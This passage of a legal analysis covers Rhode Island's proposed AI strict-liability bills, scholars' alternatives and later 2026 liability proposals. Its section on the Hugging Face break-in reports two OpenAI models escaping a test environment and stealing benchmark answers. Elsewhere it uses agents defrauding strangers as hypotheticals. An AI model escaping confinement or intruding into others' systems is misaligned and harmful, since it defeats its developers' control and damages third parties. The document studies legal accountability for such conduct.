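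The human-conduct test can also protect a careless developer. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that wrongly tells someone a poisonous mushroom is edible because it relied on a faulty database its developer supplied. Suppose a restaurant's cook asked the question and a diner fell ill. If it was reasonable to trust the database, the model's conduct passes the test, even if the developer built the database carelessly. The diner would have no claim under S 358 but could still sue the developer for negligence, because H 5224's defenses apply only to strict liability. H 8052 made both defenses "absolute," so they would also defeat other claims.

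### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models under test left their confined environment, which the developers had not anticipated, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026). The models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, the lawyer and technologist Porcaro (2026) cites reports that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. The data known to have been stolen were answers to a benchmark, which Porcaro considers fairly benign.

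If the models were large enough to be covered, a law like S 358 would have avoided some of the problems with existing law. Products liability requires a commercial sale or release, so Ramakrishnan thinks it cannot apply to a model that escapes from internal testing. H 5224 does not require a sale or release. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) had objected that developers have little control over how other companies use their models, but in this case OpenAI was running the test itself.

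Hugging Face would still have to show actual harm, which means persuading the court that its security costs qualify. Ramakrishnan considers a similar case in which a model repeatedly enters somebody's database without damaging it, and the owner spends heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. He thinks the intrusion might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, but that tort law offers no compensation. Hugging Face could still have a claim under S 358 without a tort, because the human-conduct test also covers crimes. It would then have to prove the models' intent without the presumption, which applies only to torts, though a jury could infer intent from a sophisticated hacking operation.

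The condition about anticipation has an odd effect when the developer is also the user. OpenAI would escape strict liability under H 5224 by showing that it, as the user, *could* reasonably have foreseen the break-in, whereas in a negligence case it would want to show that nobody could have. OpenAI would be reluctant to argue that the break-in was foreseeable, because this would help Hugging Face prove negligence, but the argument might still work. If OpenAI foresaw the risk and took every reasonable precaution, it would be neither strictly liable nor negligent. Even if it was careless, the rule against compensating financial loss could defeat the negligence claim.

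A court could avoid this result by deciding that a developer testing its own model is not a "user." The sponsors' press release supports that reading, since the Rhode Island General Assembly distinguishes users from developers in it and describes users as the people who would be liable for foreseeable harm. If OpenAI was not a user and there was no intermediary, nobody whose foresight mattered could have anticipated the break-in, so OpenAI would be strictly liable. But H 5224 does not define "user," so Hugging Face could not count on a court reading it that way.

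Porcaro would treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, an older term for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. A court would then not have to ask whether the models had behaved wrongfully or what their user could have anticipated. But courts have generally reserved the category for activities that threaten physical harm, and Porcaro's argument is about risks to digital infrastructure. A judge would have to extend the category considerably to award Hugging Face compensation.

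### Ramakrishnan's alternative

In October 2026, Weil called for three legal changes to hold companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties.

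Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but have judges change it in two ways. First, for financial and emotional harm, he wants courts to recognize a duty to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a human did them. As a partial precedent, he cites a New York case in which an investment bank's employee defrauded an outsider. The state's highest court allowed a claim that the bank had negligently supervised the employee, even though the loss was purely financial, because the bank knew or should have known that he might commit fraud. Ramakrishnan thinks the case against an AI developer is stronger in one respect, because the developer made the agent, while the bank only hired its employee.

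The second proposal, which he calls a behavioral malfunction doctrine, is closer to S 358. A victim who proved that a model had clearly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. The jury could find the developer negligent, but would not have to. One way to identify a malfunction would be to ask whether the model's conduct would have been an intentional tort or crime if a human had done it. In a more aggressive version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

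Strict liability would make some claims affordable. Suppose a victim has lost $100,000 and has an even chance of winning, but needs $60,000 of expert testimony about the developer's safety practices. The claim is worth $50,000 on average, less than the experts would cost, so it makes no sense to sue. If proof of the malfunction is enough to reach a jury, the victim might not need the experts. Ramakrishnan adds that experts may be hard to find at any price, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the developers, own shares in them or depend on them for access.

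S 358 compares models with negligent humans, but Ramakrishnan is more cautious about that comparison. He thinks courts can usually recognize when an agent has committed something like fraud, but that it may be incoherent to ask whether a model was "negligent" when it produced a wrong answer without intelligible reasoning. He would rather ask whether the developer was careless. That avoids the problem in the mushroom database example, where S 358 would protect a careless developer because its model behaved reasonably.

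S 358 would have helped the phishing victims more than Ramakrishnan's rule would. Even if the developer had used every known safeguard, S 358 would have made it pay, while a jury applying Ramakrishnan's rule could decide that it had done nothing wrong. But Ramakrishnan's rule, unlike S 358, is not limited to non-users or very large models, so it could help the family of someone whom a chatbot had encouraged to commit suicide.

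## Hearings, defeat in committee and the 2026 rewrite

Carson introduced H 5224 on January 29, 2025. The House Judiciary Committee heard it on February 11 and held it for further study that day, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224*. Gu and eight fellow Democrats introduced S 358 on February 21. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee rather than the new AI committee that Gu chaired. The Judiciary Committee held it on March 18, according to Open States, a bill-tracking website. The Rhode Island Senate Judiciary Committee's *Notice of Meeting* (2025) lists 17 bills for that day, most of them on criminal matters such as human trafficking, cyberstalking and the expungement of convictions. Neither AI bill advanced further, and BillTrack50 marks S 358 as dead on June 20, 2025.

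A committee that holds a bill for further study keeps it without voting for or against it. The full chamber cannot vote until the committee recommends the bill, as The Brown Daily Herald's *EACA held for further study, but advocates remain hopeful for passage* (2023) explains in the case of an abortion-coverage bill. Committees sometimes return to held bills. House Judiciary received H 5220 on the same day as Carson's bill, H 5224, and held it two weeks after holding H 5224. The committee recommended H 5220 on June 18, and the House passed it on June 20, according to Open States. Similarly, Senate Judiciary held an assault weapons ban in May and scheduled it again in June, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly. That ban was introduced on the same day as S 358.

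The votes to hold H 5224 and S 358 are therefore weak evidence of what committee members thought of them. Anchor Rising's *How To End the Tyranny of "Held For Further Study", Beginning Immediately*, a blog post attacking the practice, says that many members vote to hold the day's bills and go home before the public testifies. It also says that, in practice, the House Speaker or Senate President then decides whether a bill comes back. Neither AI bill was brought back, and the published list of actions does not explain why.

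### The 2025 testimony

Weil wrote to the House committee in support of H 5224, while TechNet and the Rhode Island Business Coalition wrote against it. Rhode Island PBS's *Rhode Island Senate Approves Rule Change to Post Written Testimony Online* (2025) reports that the Senate voted on March 13 to publish written testimony, with posting to start by March 18, the day of the S 358 hearing. The House letters are the clearest guide to how each side argued, though senators may have received others.

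Weil presented the bill as the light-touch option. It imposed no requirements before a model's release and did not cover cases in which a user had misused the model. He also reminded the committee that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had expressed concern that AI systems would misbehave even when used responsibly.

TechNet predicted that the bill would "unquestionably derail related investment in Rhode Island." That is doubtful, because a developer's liability would depend on where its model injured people, not where it had offices. A company that moved from Providence to Boston would still have to pay an injured Rhode Islander. The Rhode Island Business Coalition worried, more plausibly, that the state might lose access to the most advanced models. A developer could reduce its exposure by refusing Rhode Island customers, but could not eliminate it, because an AI agent working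 for a business in Boston can steal from someone in Providence.

TechNet preferred laws aimed at known risks in specific uses of AI, and pointed to a multistate working group drafting such a law. It asked the committee to hold H 5224 for further study. The committee did so, but it also held another bill that it later recommended, so the hold is poor evidence that TechNet persuaded anyone.

### Frazier and Weil on state liability laws

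The next public argument about S 358 was over whether states should pass such laws at all. On June 4, 2025, while the bill was still formally pending, Kevin Frazier wrote in AI Frontiers that Congress should prevent the country from splitting into fifty regulatory regimes. The US House had just passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on many state AI regulations, but Congress later dropped the moratorium.

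Frazier reasoned that because companies build AI products for a national market, they need more lawyers with each new state law, which small developers may be less able to afford than big laboratories. He expected companies to struggle with vague standards such as "reasonable protections" and "unreasonable risk," and doubted that state courts and attorneys general had the expertise to apply the new laws. He also thought it premature to rely heavily on tort law while norms for AI were still forming.

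Much of Frazier's argument does not apply to S 358. Neither of the vague phrases he quoted appears in H 5224, which gives attorneys general no role and requires no audits. The thresholds would also have exempted small developers. His point about unsettled norms is stronger, because the human-conduct test is hard to apply to general-purpose models.

Weil replied on June 12 that strict liability avoids the patchwork problem entirely because it has "no compliance component that could vary across states" and gives companies the same reason everywhere to make their models safe. He also argued that Frazier's point about unsettled norms favors liability over regulation, because regulators have to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is, something experts disagree widely about, while a court can wait for an injury and make the developer pay for it.

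The human-conduct test in S 358 would have produced different results in different states, even though Weil is right that the bill prescribed no steps. California generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential phone call, while Rhode Island requires only one party's. Suppose both states had enacted S 358 word for word, and an agent secretly recorded its calls and leaked them. The recording would be a crime in California but not in Rhode Island, so the developer might be liable only in California. It would have to program the agent to behave differently in each state or follow the stricter rule everywhere. Weil was therefore wrong to say that strict liability removes this burden, although it is tolerable because businesses already deal with such differences.

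States could also write the strict liability rule itself differently. Rhode Island alone produced two very different versions within 13 months.

A single state's law would also have given developers little reason to change their behavior. In the earlier example, a $50,000 safety measure prevented $80,000 of expected harm. If that harm were spread evenly across the US population, about 0.3% of it would fall in Rhode Island. If only Rhode Island had strict liability, the measure would save the developer about $240 in expected liability there, so the savings in liability alone would not justify buying it. The same figures weaken Frazier's concern about stifling innovation, because a developer that took no precautions would face only about $300 of expected liability in Rhode Island. Weil accepted that there was an argument for a federal liability rule, but suggested that more states could instead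 adopt laws like S 358.

He would not accept a moratorium with nothing in its place, which he said would leave "no accountability at all." That claim is too strong. Frazier expected lawsuits like Megan Garcia's against Character.AI to continue and to set the rules by default. But such suits rely on existing law, so they would not have filled the gap that S 358 addressed.

Congress took up federal pre-emption again in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. A law like S 358 might have survived on the argument that it regulates compensation for injuries, not development, but developers would have answered that it was meant to change how they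 build models.

### What H 8052 changed

Carson introduced H 8052 on February 27, 2026, with three co-sponsors. The bill keeps H 5224's human-conduct test, presumption about mental states and exclusion of defamation, but differs from it in four important ways.

The 2026 rewrite, H 8052, has no size thresholds. A developer is anyone who performs the "initial training" of an AI system, either by training a model or fine-tuning an existing one. The definition of an AI system is broad enough to include a spam filter. A clinic that spent $20,000 adapting a model to its paperwork would not have been a developer under H 5224 but probably would be under H 8052. Frazier's concern about small companies, which was a weak objection to S 358, is a serious objection to the rewrite.

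H 8052 also dropped the rule that only non-users could sue. The family of a teenager whom a chatbot had encouraged to kill himself could have sued under it, provided that a human who behaved like the chatbot would have committed a tort or crime. On the same condition, a passenger injured in a driverless car or a bank customer whose savings the bank's AI agent had misdirected could have sued.

The third change is that a developer no longer escapes liability merely because a user or intermediary could have anticipated the model's conduct. The user or intermediary must have intended the conduct, or it must have been "a consequence of negligence" on their part. This is much closer to Weil's principle that the developer should pay when everyone else is innocent.

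H 8052 can still leave people who lose only money without compensation. If a careless user fails to notice that an agent is defrauding strangers, the developer is not strictly liable, because the user was negligent. The strangers may be unable to recover from the user either, because their loss is purely financial. The new condition is also harsh on injured users. Rhode Island courts normally reduce a careless plaintiff's damages in proportion to their fault, but under H 8052 a user whose carelessness contributed to the model's conduct could lose the strict liability claim altogether.

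The fourth change could have left some victims worse off than if the legislature had done nothing. H 5224's two defenses did not affect ordinary negligence claims, but H 8052 made each an "absolute defense to liability, including liability under the common law or existing statutes." A developer that proved its model had met the human standard of care would therefore also defeat an ordinary negligence claim.

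The table shows how both bills would apply to cases from earlier sections, assuming that the defenses in H 8052 cover every AI system and that the carmaker trained its own driving software.

| Case | Existing law | H 5224 | H 8052 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent too small for the thresholds defrauds strangers, though its user was careful | Strangers must prove the developer careless | Same as existing law | Developer is strictly liable |
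| A driverless car brakes as well as a careful driver but lacks a cheap sensor that would have saved a child | Family can sue over the missing sensor | Same as existing law | Developer has an absolute defense |
| A model reasonably trusts a database that its developer built carelessly, and a diner eats a poisonous mushroom | Diner can sue over the database | Same as existing law | Developer has an absolute defense |

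The capabilities-failure defense might also apply to contract claims. Suppose a warehouse buys a forecasting model with a written guarantee of its accuracy, and the forecasts are much worse than promised. A human forecaster could have made the same errors without negligence, so this is a capabilities failure. Read literally, H 8052 would defeat the warehouse's claim on the guarantee. A court might avoid that result by holding that a bad bargain is not an "injury," but the developer would have a decent argument based on the phrase "liability under the common law." The defenses could not block claims under federal law, because a state legislature cannot override it.

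### A term without a definition

Both defenses in H 8052 protect the developer of a "covered model or covered model derivative." The drafters deleted the definitions of those terms along with the thresholds, so it is unclear which developers could use the defenses.

A court might read "covered model" as any AI system to which the bill applies. This is the most natural fix, and it produces the results in the table. The court could also borrow the definition from H 5224, in which case only developers of the largest models would get the defenses. A clinic that had modestly fine-tuned a model would then have less protection than OpenAI, which nobody can have intended. If the court gave the term no effect, no developer could use the defenses. Victims would keep all their existing claims, but two subsections of the bill would be pointless.

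The same omission affects who counts as a developer. H 8052 defines "fine-tuning" as adjusting the weights of a covered model or covered model derivative, so the clinic could argue that it had not fine-tuned anything under that definition. I expect a court would reject this argument if it read "covered model" broadly, but the clinic would have to pay a lawyer to settle the question.

### The 2026 hearing

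The House Judiciary Committee held H 8052 for further study on March 26, 2026, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052*. A Rhode Island resident wrote in support of the bill, arguing that companies should be responsible for AI systems as they are for employees.

The Rhode Island Business Coalition opposed H 8052 in a letter that largely repeated its 2025 letter. It still described the bill as covering harm to non-users, although the rewrite had removed that limit. It also reused the example of a medical-billing start-up founded by two Brown University students. In 2025 the coalition had acknowledged that the start-up was too small for the bill to regulate. The coalition left that sentence out of the new letter, but did not point out that the students could themselves be liable under H 8052 if they had trained or fine-tuned their own model.

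In a letter dated April 1, six days after the hold, TechNet called the two defenses narrow and inadequate, without mentioning that they might protect its members from lawsuits they already faced. It asked for other defenses, including reasonable care and compliance with recognized safety frameworks. A reasonable-care defense would have turned the bill into a negligence rule with the burden of proof on the developer instead of the victim. This rule would have roughly matched the more aggressive version of Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, and it would still have helped victims who could not find out what happened inside the company.

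*What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) lists H 8052, which had no Senate counterpart, among the session's failures. The legislature did pass narrower AI laws that year, including one that requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and another that bars AI from practicing therapy. These laws set rules for companies in particular settings, much as TechNet had recommended in 2025, but leave open who pays when an AI agent harms a third party.

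### Similar proposals elsewhere in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a model bill that any state could adopt. It applies when a frontier model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The deaths can come from separate accidents within a year. Victims, whether users or not, must prove that the model caused the harm, but they don't have to show that its conduct would be wrongful in a human or that its user was innocent. If a terrorist used a model to make a weapon that killed 200 people, the victims' families would have a claim under the ARCH Act but not under S 358. If an agent's unforeseeable error killed one person, the family could have a claim only under S 358. The ARCH Act's proposed computing threshold also differs,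 because it depends on whether the developer has ever conducted a training run above 10^26 operations. A developer that had done so would be covered for its smaller models too, if they were capable enough. Unlike H 8052, the ARCH Act expressly preserves existing claims.

Break-ins by AI agents that summer drew attention in Congress to liability for harm to outsiders. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wanted to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, while experts warned that existing law might not cover rogue agents. In October, Trahan, who had co-written the pre-emption draft, released a draft CLAIM Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would make it easier for third parties, roughly the non-users whom S 358 protected, to sue developers whose agents cause harm. Senators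 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill confined to hacking. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that this bill would expose both developers and operators of AI agents to civil and criminal liability. It therefore covers fewer wrongs than S 358 but more defendants, and it adds criminal penalties.

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, introduced in October 2026, would protect users, whom S 358 left out. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that the bill would treat chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care. A grieving parent like Garcia could benefit, but strangers defrauded by an agent could not. The bill is based on model legislation from three consumer and privacy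 groups, and in mid-November it was still before the Assembly Appropriations Committee.
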